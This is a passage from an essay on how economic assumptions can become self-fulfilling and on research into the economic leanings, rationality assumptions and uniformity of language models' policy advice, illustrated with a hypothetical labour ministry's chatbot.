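Views about how people behave could come true more directly, because people can learn and act on them. In 2005 the organisational scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued that the assumption of self-interest comes true in this way through institutional design, norms and language. Suppose a health ministry decides that nurses work only for money and pays them for each patient they treat. A nurse who stays to help a colleague now loses pay, so the design of the job discourages helping. New nurses see that nobody stays to help and learn that looking after yourself is normal. Managers begin to call patients "throughput", which makes it seem odd to ask what nurses owe them.

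Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss replied in 2009 that reality limits this process, since false theories tend to fail when people use them. If the ministry is wrong about nurses, some will leave, patients will do worse, and the ministry will have a reason to drop the scheme. This reply is convincing for a hospital that competes for staff with hospitals that trust their nurses, but less so for a national pay scheme, because the ministry has nothing to compare it with and may blame the departures on something else. The reply also applies to plainly false theories, whereas most people are self-interested some of the time, so a policy can make them more self-interested without having to create the motive.

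The main evidence is the behaviour of economics students in experiments such as Marwell and Ames's. Among the later studies that Lowe cites, Carter and Irons (1991) and Frank and Schulze (2000) found signs that people who are more selfish choose to study economics, while Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) and Baumann and Rose (2011) found signs that the training changes people. If selection explains the whole gap between economics students and others, the gap should exist before the first lecture and stay the same, whereas a gap caused by training should grow during the course. Marwell and Ames had no earlier measurements of their students, so their result fits either explanation.

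Giving people a lesson they did not choose avoids the problem. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) cites an experiment by Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) in which a brief economics lesson changed how people acted towards each other, including how much they gave to a public good. This supports the training explanation, though a choice in a laboratory soon after a lesson is weak evidence about behaviour years later. Ferraro and colleagues thought that training works by strengthening "beliefs in the pervasiveness, appropriateness, and desirability of self-interested behavior", but acknowledged that none of the studies they drew on had tested this.

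What people learn also affects their economic views. Ash and colleagues mention a short video about the economics of redistribution that increased support for progressive taxes, and a reform of the Chinese school curriculum that made students more sceptical of free markets.

Even if training explains the whole gap, it could hardly have changed a country's behaviour by itself. Suppose one person in fifty studies economics and gives 20% of their resources to a public good instead of the 50% that everyone else gives. The national average falls from 50% to 49.4%. To change a country's behaviour, a belief in self-interest would have to reach far more people than economics courses do, or shape how the institutions they work in are run, as in the example of the nurses.

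### Judges at the beach

Between 1976 and 1998, hundreds of American federal judges took a two-week course in economics. Henry Manne, who helped lead the movement to apply economics to law, ran it with money from businesses and conservative foundations. The teachers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. But George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne gave the liberals safe topics: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended.

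Ash and colleagues used the course to test whether economic ideas change official decisions. Judges who signed up may already have been different from those who did not, so the researchers compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of judges in the same court who attended in other years. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so judges in the same court should have received similar cases. For much of the period, more judges applied than the course could take, and Manne admitted them in order of application, so the year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck.

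The data covered about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences. After the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and voted against federal labour and environmental agencies more often, by about 16 percentage points. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs and about 4 points for drug crimes, though the increase for drug crimes could have been chance. A smaller effect on drug sentences would fit a course whose teachers included Friedman, who supported legalising drugs.

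These effects are large for two weeks of lectures, but some are better supported than others. Judges may already have been turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended. That trend disappears in several other versions of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues cannot rule out that it explains part of the result. The effect on agency votes also disappears if the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year of work. Because all the judges in the comparison eventually took the course, the design can only detect effects over a few years. It also cannot show how judges who never applied would have reacted.

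The course also gave judges a ranking of goals by treating economic efficiency as the main test of a good rule. Their decisions could bind people who had never heard of the course. The Supreme Court reviews fewer than one in a hundred decisions of the federal appeal courts, and lower courts must follow the rest as precedent. By the late 1990s, around half of appeal cases had at least one judge who had taken the course. This is a strong route to entrenchment, because a precedent stays in force after the judges who set it have forgotten the course or retired.

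Ash and colleagues show that judges sentenced more harshly after the course, but this is not evidence that the economic assumptions came true. Economists who wrote about crime argued that people weigh the expected punishment against the gain, so harsher sentences should deter them. The study did not test whether would-be offenders responded to the harsher sentences, or whether firms became more productive when the agencies lost more cases. The course changed how judges saw a case and what they decided, but everyone else may have behaved as before.

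### Which assumptions a policy can confirm

Officials can most easily make an assumption come true when it concerns something they decide themselves. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017), who found that after training in finance, utility regulators set prices closer to those that standard finance theory recommends. The prices moved closer to the theory because the regulators set them, which does not mean that investors think the way the theory describes.

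A policy based on a low estimate of what people or an economy can do can also make that estimate true, by reducing what they can do. A ministry that believes the unemployed in a declining town can no longer do skilled work may close the local training centre. After five years without work or training, many of them will have lost their skills. Potential output in Europe probably followed this pattern. The opposite belief is harder to confirm, because people don't gain skills just because a ministry assumes they have them.

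Acting on a claim about what a policy will achieve is less likely to make the claim true, because the result also depends on people who do not share the assumption. Italy's government cut spending and raised taxes between 2011 and 2013 to bring its debt under control. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *From Potential Output to Full Employment* reports that Italy's debt rose by about 15 percentage points of GDP over the same period. Italy's recession had other causes too, but when cuts shrink the economy, the same debt becomes a larger share of GDP.

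The chatbot's advice on the minimum wage assumes that employers compete hard for workers, which is even harder to make true by acting on it. Governments can make employers compete, for example by banning agreements between firms not to hire each other's staff. But a ministry that believes employers already compete has no reason to look for such agreements. It will keep the minimum wage low and leave the agreements in place, so employers will still face less competition than it assumes.

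## Which economic assumptions language models carry

The labour ministry's chatbot and its assumption that a higher minimum wage reduces employment are hypothetical, and real language models may make different assumptions. Depending on the test, their answers seem to favour government intervention, agree with free-market economists, or give more weight to jobs than to inflation. These results conflict less than they appear to, because each test measures something different.

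### Mistakes about published findings

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested language models on 10,490 causal findings from leading economics and finance journals. In each finding, a change raised an outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. The researchers gave each model a description of the setting and asked it to predict which of the four results the study found.

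Lee and colleagues call a view market-oriented if it expects good results mainly from markets, and intervention-oriented if it expects them from government action to correct markets. To find the contested questions, they had four language models work out what each side would expect, without showing them the actual results. On the minimum wage, for example, a market-oriented economist would expect employment to fall and an intervention-oriented one would expect it to hold up. The two sides' expectations differed on about a tenth of the findings. In 878 of these cases the published result matched one side, and Lee and colleagues compared how often 20 models predicted it correctly:

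| | Correct when the finding fits intervention-oriented expectations | Correct when it fits market-oriented expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |

Anyone can download an open model, while developers keep closed ones on their own computers. All but the last three of the 20 models in the table did better on the intervention-oriented findings. The gap was 20 percentage points in healthcare, 15 in welfare and redistribution, and 1 in trade, which had only 38 findings to test. Labour economics fell between these extremes.

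The models' higher accuracy on intervention-oriented findings does not by itself show that they are biased, because 57.7% of the 878 findings fit intervention-oriented expectations. In a simpler test with only two possible answers, a model could reliably answer 30% of the questions correctly and pick the rest at random, choosing the intervention-oriented answer 57.7% of the time to match that answer's share of the findings. It would get 70.4% of the intervention-oriented findings and 59.6% of the market-oriented ones right. The actual averages across all 20 models were 70.3% and 59.8%.

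The direction of the mistakes is more informative, since the guessing model would make equally many in each direction. Among the closed models, mistakes towards intervention outnumbered mistakes towards the market by about 2 in every 100. Among the open models, the difference was about 7 in every 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, mistakes towards the market were more common, by 10 in every 100. So most models lean towards intervention, but much less than the gap in accuracy suggests.

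Lee and colleagues also checked whether the market-oriented findings were harder to predict. They had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each finding, then compared 352 findings from each side, matched by rating and field. The average gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. If the ratings are sound, difficulty is not the main explanation, but the models could still be guessing. A model that has learned that published studies usually favour intervention will still guess that way when the two sides have equal numbers of findings.

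That habit is sensible for predicting what journals have published. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that journals may prefer studies in which government action works. If they do, the habit would mislead a ministry that wants to know what its own policy will do, because unpublished studies are also part of the evidence.

Some of the lean towards intervention seems to arise after pretraining. Lee and colleagues tested two Qwen models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Before this training, mistakes for and against intervention were close to balanced. Afterwards, mistakes towards intervention outnumbered the others by about 10 in every 100 for one model and 17 for the other. Both models shifted in the same direction, but two models from one developer are limited evidence.

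An official can't reliably correct a model's lean by pasting one study with the opposite result into the question. Lee and colleagues tested something similar by giving each model one example from a related paper before asking it about a new finding. When the new finding was market-oriented, the closed models got 66.5% right after a market-oriented example and 66.9% after an intervention-oriented one. But Qwen 3-14B did 18 points better after the market-oriented example than after the intervention-oriented one, and Claude Opus 4.6 did 11 points worse.

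The weakest part of the study is that language models decided what each side would expect, and some of these models came from the same families as the models under test. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of these classifications; one accepted 94% and the other 98%. However, they saw each classification before judging it, and it is easier to accept a plausible classification than to reach the same one independently.

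### Agreement with leading economists

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) asked 15 models whether they agreed with 885 statements about policy, and compared the replies with 45,983 answers from 179 economists. The statements and the economists' answers came from polls of prominent economists that a University of Chicago research centre, now called the Clark Center, has run since 2011. Each model had to choose one of five answers, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and explain its choice in a sentence or two.

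American economists sometimes divide their departments into "Freshwater" ones near the Great Lakes, which traditionally trust markets, and "Saltwater" ones on the coasts, which are more open to government intervention. Gürdal and Torul counted economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as Freshwater, and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as Saltwater. On the same question, 13 of the 15 models were significantly more likely to give the same answer as a Freshwater economist than as an economist in neither group.

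This may not contradict what Lee and colleagues found, because the comparison group matters. Models often matched Saltwater economists unusually well too, and the Freshwater advantage was larger than the Saltwater one in only 10 of the 15 models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Freshwater advantage was 3.8 percentage points and the Saltwater advantage was 1.9. For GPT-5.2, the two were practically equal. An economist's employer is also a rough guide to their views. Richard Thaler, for example, is at Chicago but won a Nobel prize for work on how people depart from textbook rationality.

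The models' answering style may also explain part of the result. They chose "Strongly Agree" 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the economists, and chose "Agree" nearly twice as often as the economists did. Because Gürdal and Torul counted only identical answers as a match, an economist who often agrees strongly will rarely match a model, whatever they think about markets. If Harvard's economists are more emphatic than Chicago's, the models would look closer to Chicago even if their answers reflected no view on markets.

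Gürdal and Torul attribute the missing "Strongly Agree" to training with human ratings, which may reward neutral answers. That is plausible, but a general reluctance to sound certain should also have reduced "Strongly Disagree", which the models chose almost as often as the economists did (2.7% of the time against 3.1%).

To see whether the models' explanations were stronger than their answers, Gürdal and Torul scored the explanations separately. For every statement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a sample justification for each of the five answers. An OpenAI model then turned the samples and the real explanation into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that tend to be close together when texts have similar meanings. A formula converts the similarities into percentages:

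share of an answer = e^(similarity to its sample / 0.01) ÷ the sum of the same quantity for all five answers

Suppose a model explains that a moderate rise in the minimum wage would help many workers and cost few jobs. With invented similarities, the scoring would work like this:

| Sample justification | Similarity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Agree | 0.69 | 26.5% |
| Agree | 0.70 | 72.1% |
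| Uncertain | 0.66 | 1.3% |
| Disagree | 0.62 | under 0.1% |
| Strongly Disagree | 0.60 | under 0.1% |

If "Strongly Disagree" counts as 1 and "Strongly Agree" as 5, the explanation scores 4.25. Dividing by 0.01 makes the shares very sensitive to small differences in similarity. If the similarity to the "Strongly Agree" sample were 0.72 instead of 0.69, its share would rise from 27% to 88%.

On this measure, 22% of the models' reasoning fell under "Strongly Agree" and 14% under "Strongly Disagree". Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning shows more conviction than their answers, but some of that apparent conviction could be noise in the scoring. Random scoring would put 20% in each category, and the actual shares all lie between 14% and 24%. The reasoning scores also matched the economists' most common answer much less often than the models' direct answers did, 38% against 65%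 for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

The same caution applies to another of their results, that the models' reasoning leans in the opposite direction from their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated replies from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who is fairly open to intervention, and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who favours markets. On the 346 statements where the simulated replies clearly disagreed, the reasoning of 14 of the 15 models was closer to the simulated Acemoglu's. The comparison would be worth repeating with the two economists' own writing.

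Two other findings do not depend on the reasoning scores. The models did worst on statements that divided the economists, which are often the ones ministers need help with. All 15 models also agreed more with the American panel than with the European one; for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 3 points. A European labour ministry may therefore be getting advice that suits American employers slightly better than employers in its own country.

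### Which goals come first

Choosing a policy requires goals as well as forecasts. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) used a conjoint experiment to study how language models rank goals. This method, common in political science, varies several features of a proposal at once to measure how much each one matters.

In the July 2025 version of the study, GPT-4o-mini played a minister or central bank governor deciding on one of five policies, such as a fiscal stimulus or a tax reform. It received staff forecasts for seven outcomes, each either high or low, and scored the policy from 0 to 100. Chupilkin ran all 128 combinations of outcomes 100 times for each policy, which produced 64,000 scores.

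| Forecast | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| High unemployment | −15.9 |
| High environmental harm | −14.5 |
| High inequality | −14.3 |
| High risk of bank trouble | −12.7 |
| High public debt | −9.0 |
| High inflation | −7.1 |
| High growth | +2.9 |

Four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also gave the most weight to unemployment when they judged the stimulus, and fairly little to inflation and growth. Chupilkin was surprised that growth mattered least. In the December 2025 version, however, most models strongly preferred high growth, low unemployment and low inequality to low inflation and low debt.

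Growth ranked so low in July partly because its forecasts varied less than those for inflation. "Low" growth meant an extra half a percentage point and "high" growth an extra two points, so both options were improvements, while "low" inflation was about 2% and "high" inflation was 5%. For each percentage point, growth moved the score by about 2 points and inflation by about 2.4. Growth might well have ranked first if the forecasts had offered a choice between a boom and a recession. The evidence for the model's concern for jobs and equality is stronger, because that concern appears in both versions and persisted in December even when the model was setting interest rates.

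Chupilkin calls this ranking left of centre, but that label is a poor guide to what a model will recommend. Suppose two chatbots both put low unemployment first, but only one predicts that raising the minimum wage would destroy jobs. That one advises the ministry against a rise, and the other advises in favour. Chupilkin's experiment cannot distinguish these chatbots, because its questions supplied the forecasts. Lee and colleagues' test could, but it would not distinguish two chatbots that predict the same job losses and differ on whether higher pay is worth them. All four chatbots might give the same answers as most economists to the Clark Center's statements.

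The format of a question can also change a model's apparent political position. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared them with 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models resembled the left-wing parties on the questionnaire but were closest to the centre parties when they voted on real Swiss referendums. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether these were progressive or conservative. A minister would learn more from knowing that a model tends to vote no than from knowing its position between left and right.

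These leanings also change from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues found that the newest models they tested were the least likely to favour intervention-oriented findings. In Gürdal and Torul's data, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reasoned more like the simulated Cochrane than older ones did, while newer models from Google and DeepSeek reasoned more like the simulated Acemoglu. The most recent models in either study were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so a ministry that wants to know how its current chatbot leans would have to run new tests.

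### How rational models expect people to be

Forecasting a policy's effects also requires predicting how people will react to it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked several models, including GPT-4o, to predict or imitate people's choices, and compared the results with a large collection of real decisions. Suppose someone can have $45 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a person who cares only about the average will take it, but many people prefer the certain $45. The models' predictions were closer to the choices of someone who cares only about the average than to the choices people made.

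People make a similar mistake about each other, because they also tend to assume that others act rationally. When Liu and colleagues asked models what someone's choice revealed about their preferences, the models' inferences were much like those that people draw. The models may therefore have learned how people explain behaviour better than they learned the behaviour itself, since most writing about behaviour contains such explanations.

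The same tendency appears in games. In one version of the "beauty contest", named after a comparison by John Maynard Keynes, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and perfectly rational players who know that the others are rational too all pick 0. Real players stop after a few steps. If their average is 36, the winning number is 24, and someone who picks 5 has overestimated how many steps ahead the others would think.

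Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had language models play games of this kind against various types of opponent. HSE University reported in *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* that the models, including ChatGPT and Claude, overestimated both first-year students and experienced scientists, and often lost as a result.

One experiment hints that this assumption could be slightly self-fulfilling. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which compiles such comparisons, cites Barak and Costa-Gomes, who found that people choose significantly lower numbers when they play against language models than when they play against other people. Perhaps they expect a machine to reason further, so they reason further themselves and choose numbers closer to what the theory predicts. But this was a laboratory game, and the players were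 competing directly against a machine.

Assuming that people are rational can lead to bad advice. Suppose the labour ministry considers a wage supplement of $500 a year, which low-paid workers must claim by filling in a form that takes two hours. A rational worker would fill it in, because doing so earns $250 an hour, far more than a low-paid job pays. A chatbot that assumes workers are rational will therefore forecast that nearly all of them will claim the supplement. In practice, some workers never hear of it, and others put off the form or give up halfway. The ministry may then conclude from the low number of claims that few workers needed the money.

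Being rational is different from being selfish, and models are not particularly selfish in their own choices. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2025), models divided money between themselves and someone else. Most favoured equal splits, and they disliked inequality more than people in similar experiments did. The review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) also reports that models were more cooperative and altruistic than the median person. The economics in their training data has evidently not made them behave like the economics students in Marwell and Ames's experiments, who gave little to the public good.

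But a model that shares generously may still expect employers to be ruthless, and the official is asking about employers. The models also became less generous when Cook and colleagues disguised the social side of the game, moving towards taking as much as they could. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested avoided risk when choosing investments, but that the measured preferences also changed with the wording of the prompt.

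In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models many experiments from psychology and economics that were designed to reveal human biases. Large advanced models often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs, which usually have a correct answer, but as models improved, their responses to questions about preferences became more human rather than more rational. Newer models may therefore imitate people's tastes better than the ones Liu and colleagues tested, but they may not predict people's mistakes about probability.

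### Policies tested on simulated people

Some economists want to use language models as substitutes for people in experiments. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) calls such a substitute *Homo silicus*. A researcher describes a person and a situation, and the model answers as that person. These simulations take minutes and cost very little, so a ministry could test a policy on thousands of simulated employers before announcing it.

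Horton and colleagues raise the problem of performativity themselves, citing MacKenzie. The training data includes much of published social science, so simulated people may behave as economic theories predict because the model was trained on those theories. Horton and colleagues don't think this is always bad, and compare the model to a good student of game theory who can apply a learned principle to a game that wasn't in the textbook. If the theory is correct, simulated people who follow it will behave more like real ones.

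Simulating people with a language model works when a ministry already trusts the theory behind the simulation and wants to know what follows from it, but not when the ministry needs to test that theory. Suppose the ministry asks 1,000 simulated employers what they would do if the minimum wage rose by 10%, and 600 reply that they would cut staff. All 1,000 replies come from one model trained on many textbooks in which employers cut staff, even though the result looks like a survey. The theory has come true inside the simulation without anything changing in the economy. If an official then cites the 600 employers as evidence, the assumption becomes more entrenched than if the chatbot had just stated it.

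Horton and colleagues simulated the effect of a minimum wage on employers hiring a dishwasher from applicants with different experience and pay demands. When a minimum wage of $15 an hour forced applicants who had asked for less to raise their demands, the simulated employers hired more experienced people at higher wages. Horton had earlier found the same pattern among real employers in a field experiment. The agreement is encouraging, but the simulation cannot show how many dishwashers a restaurant would employ, because it only models who gets the job. The size of the effect also depended on what the model had to assume, and it grew when the prompt mentioned that the usual wage was $12.

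Another of their simulations shows how simulated people can turn into stereotypes. In a well-known 1986 survey, 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question, varying the size of the price rise and the political identity it was given, from socialist to libertarian. As expected, the socialists objected more than the libertarians. But in about half of the combinations of identity and price, all 100 replies were identical, which would be unlikely among 100 real people who shared a political identity.

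Horton and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can mislead and recommend checking the results against real people. They also have a stake in the method, since Horton advises Anthropic and all three researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations. They argue that simulated people are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique than older economic models, because a language model can reason about a new policy instead of following a fixed rule.

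Recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that language models weigh price and quality the way one economic theory says people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a better but more expensive one. People are more likely to choose an expensive jam, for example, when they think of it as a treat. The theory says this is because they pay more attention to quality and less to price. The average model was also more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt presented it as a treat as when the prompt presented the purchase as practical. But in the ten models where Sun and colleagues could measure these changes in attention, only about a quarter of the tests showed both.

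A simulation can therefore reproduce what people do now and still mispredict what they will do when a policy changes their situation. Suppose a finance ministry wants to tax luxury food and first checks that its simulated shoppers buy as much expensive jam as real ones. If real shoppers hardly look at the price of a treat but the simulated ones do, real shoppers will keep buying the jam and pay the tax while the simulated ones switch to a cheaper jar. The ministry will then expect much less revenue than it would collect.

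## Whether different models and users get the same advice

Chatbots could make economic advice more uniform in three ways. One model may give every official who asks about the minimum wage roughly the same figure for job losses. Models from different companies may agree, so an official would gain little by checking ChatGPT's figure against Claude's. And the briefings officials write may become more alike, even after they edit the chatbot's text.

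We need separate evidence on whether one model gives consistent answers, whether different models give the same answers, and whether officials' briefings end up alike. A model can give the same answer every time even if competing models give different ones. Briefings can also vary when the models agree, because officials ask them such different questions. Ministers see only the briefings, but most of the evidence is about chatbots' answers, which researchers can collect much more easily.

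### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can be a mistake for everyone to use the same algorithm, even when it gives better advice than people do and nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can have its own manager rank the applicants or use an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

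In an invented example, three applicants would bring a firm $20,000, $10,000 and nothing. A manager puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Suppose errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of rankings in which an order becomes less likely the more pairs of applicants it gets wrong. Each firm can then expect to gain:

| | Rival uses its own manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
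|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own manager | $12,415 | $12,288 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $12,766 | $12,358 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then expects $12,358, less than the $12,415 it would expect if both had kept their managers. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the best applicant last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second manager might have noticed the mistake.

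Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen no matter how good the managers are, as long as two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant on either list must still be worth more on average than the runner-up on that list. Also, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival ranks less accurately. In the example, each firm loses only $57, and this loss would disappear if the algorithm were much better than the managers.

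Employers already share algorithms in this way when hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms, and found that people would need to apply widely to make sure a human considered them. This result does not apply directly to labour ministries, because they do not compete with each other for a single best minimum wage.

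Raghavan has since taken a milder view, concluding with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture, in which everyone relies on one algorithm, is less harmful than its critics suppose. They reject the common complaint that it shuts more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same whichever algorithms firms use. They give more weight to the concern that monoculture loses information, since several algorithms of similar quality can correct each other's errors and lead firms to try a wider range of people.

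The point about information does apply to ministries. If ten governments get ten different estimates of how many jobs a higher minimum wage will cost, they will probably choose different wages, and economists can compare what happens. If all ten get the same warning and choose the same small rise, economists have no such differences to compare, and the assumption behind the warning could become entrenched in all ten countries. Hedden and Raghavan point out that one system combining many algorithms could do at least as well as the separate algorithms, but they are unsure whether it is practical.

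### Budgets for Spain and Germany

The most direct test of agreement on economic policy is *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, by Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026). They told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to act as public policy experts and divide a national social budget among 72 budget lines in twelve areas. The budget was $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany. Each model produced six budgets for each country, for a total of 48.

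All four models departed from what European governments actually spend, and mostly in the same direction:

| Area | Approximate actual share | Average of the four models | Equal split among the 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% | 7% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
| Family and children | 8–10% | 6% | 8% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% | 10% |

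Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, which pays more attention to housing and youth unemployment than to pensions. That is plausible, but the form the models filled in probably also explains part of the pattern. It had seven lines for housing and only five for pensions. The last column of the table shows what each area would have received if a model had divided the money equally among the lines. For pensions, health and housing, the models' averages are closer to that split than to real spending. The instructions also named the housing crisis and youth unemployment among Spain's problems.

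The comparison with real spending has another flaw. The actual shares for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing add up to more than 90%, but the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment from the same budget. Any model that gave a reasonable amount to schools had to give less to pensions.

Models also gave substantially different advice even when their budgets were highly correlated. Claude's average budget for Spain had a correlation of 0.99 with DeepSeek's across all budget lines, where 1 is the maximum. But a correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Claude gave pensions 25.6% of the Spanish budget and DeepSeek gave them 16.4%, a difference of about $36 billion. GPT-4o gave them 7.9%.

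Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report that the models differed significantly in all eleven areas they tested for Spain and in nine of eleven for Germany. Some of their test statistics are too large to come from six budgets per model, so they seem to have counted lines from the same budget as separate evidence. That would make the results look more certain than they are. Still, the gap between Claude and GPT-4o on Spanish pensions is far larger than the variation among either model's own budgets.

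How consistent each model was depended on the question. Claude allocated between 24% and 26% of the budget to pensions in all six budgets for Spain, but anywhere from 15% to 26% in those for Germany. DeepSeek's allocation to health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24%, so two officials who asked it the same question could have received very different budgets. Yet GPT-4o and DeepSeek gave Spain and Germany almost the same budget on average, even though the instructions described different problems in each country. Newer models have since replaced all four, and they may be more consistent or more similar to each other.

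### Advice to bet on AI

Models from different companies agreed more clearly about the prospects of AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. None of the 100 questions mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists and usually ranked first when it did. It was in nearly every list of start-ups and fields of study, in 61% of career lists and in 41% of investment lists.

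These lists do not show that the models are biased, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The questions also asked for the best options "right now" or used similar phrases, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite evidence that such phrases make models recommend AI more often. They therefore ran two more tests with official American figures.

In two tests, all 11 models skewed their estimates in favour of AI. In the first, they estimated salaries for 2,004 jobs, half of them in AI and half closely matched jobs outside it. On average, they overestimated the AI salaries by 11% and the others by 3.5%. Changing an ordinary job title to an AI one, and nothing else in the description, raised the estimate by about 10%, whereas the official figures for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. In the second test, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates university programmes had awarded,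 and their overestimate was about 28% larger for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes.

The salary test may exaggerate the bias because its official figure is the going rate for an occupation in an area, which may be less than the employer pays. If employers pay AI specialists well above the going rate, a model that estimated their salaries accurately would look too optimistic. The results for degrees do not have this problem, and they show a bias in the same direction.

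If enough people followed such advice, they could help bring about the boom it assumes. Savers who buy shares in AI companies push up the price, which makes the advice look good and lets the companies raise money more cheaply. New AI start-ups hire AI specialists, which raises salaries. But if too many students train for those jobs, salaries will fall, as with the electricians in the earlier example. Following the advice could therefore make a forecast about investment come true but a forecast about pay fail. AI was least common in the investment lists, where people acting on the advice could most easily make it look right. Trabelsi and colleagues did not test whether anyone acts on the advice, and investors had many other reasons to put money into AI.

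### How much agreement is too much

Models may also agree because they are right. All competent models will say that Spain has more unemployment than Germany, which is no cause for concern. To show that models agree too much, a researcher needs a baseline for how often they would agree if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the choice of baseline can determine whether models appear to agree too much.

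Two models can be right and wrong on the same questions more often than their average accuracy suggests, without sharing any faults, if some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly. If the questions are equally hard and the models' mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%, so their results should match 58% of the time. Now suppose half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 45% right. The models still average 70%, but their results should match 70.5% of the time, even if their mistakes are unrelated within each half.

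Jo and colleagues applied this reasoning to two large collections of exam-style questions, one answered by 72 models and the other by 451. After they accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement that earlier researchers had reported disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same false claim, they will all get the question wrong, and the method will classify it as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated to each other, and their similarity appeared only after other companies' models were added. In the larger collection, models also fell into groups that seemed to reflect who had built them rather than what they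 were good at, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there.

The dispute matters more to computer scientists than to the labour ministry. If every chatbot forecasts that a 10% rise in the minimum wage will eliminate 2% of low-paid jobs, every official who asks will get the same figure, whether the models share a fault or the question is just hard. The baseline helps to decide whether someone should try to fix the models, but it doesn't change how their agreement affects policy.

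### What people leave to the model

Even if every chatbot gave the same answer, officials could still write different briefings. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for this kind of difference in software, where an idea is easier to separate from how people express it. He collected 61,565 programs that people submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026.

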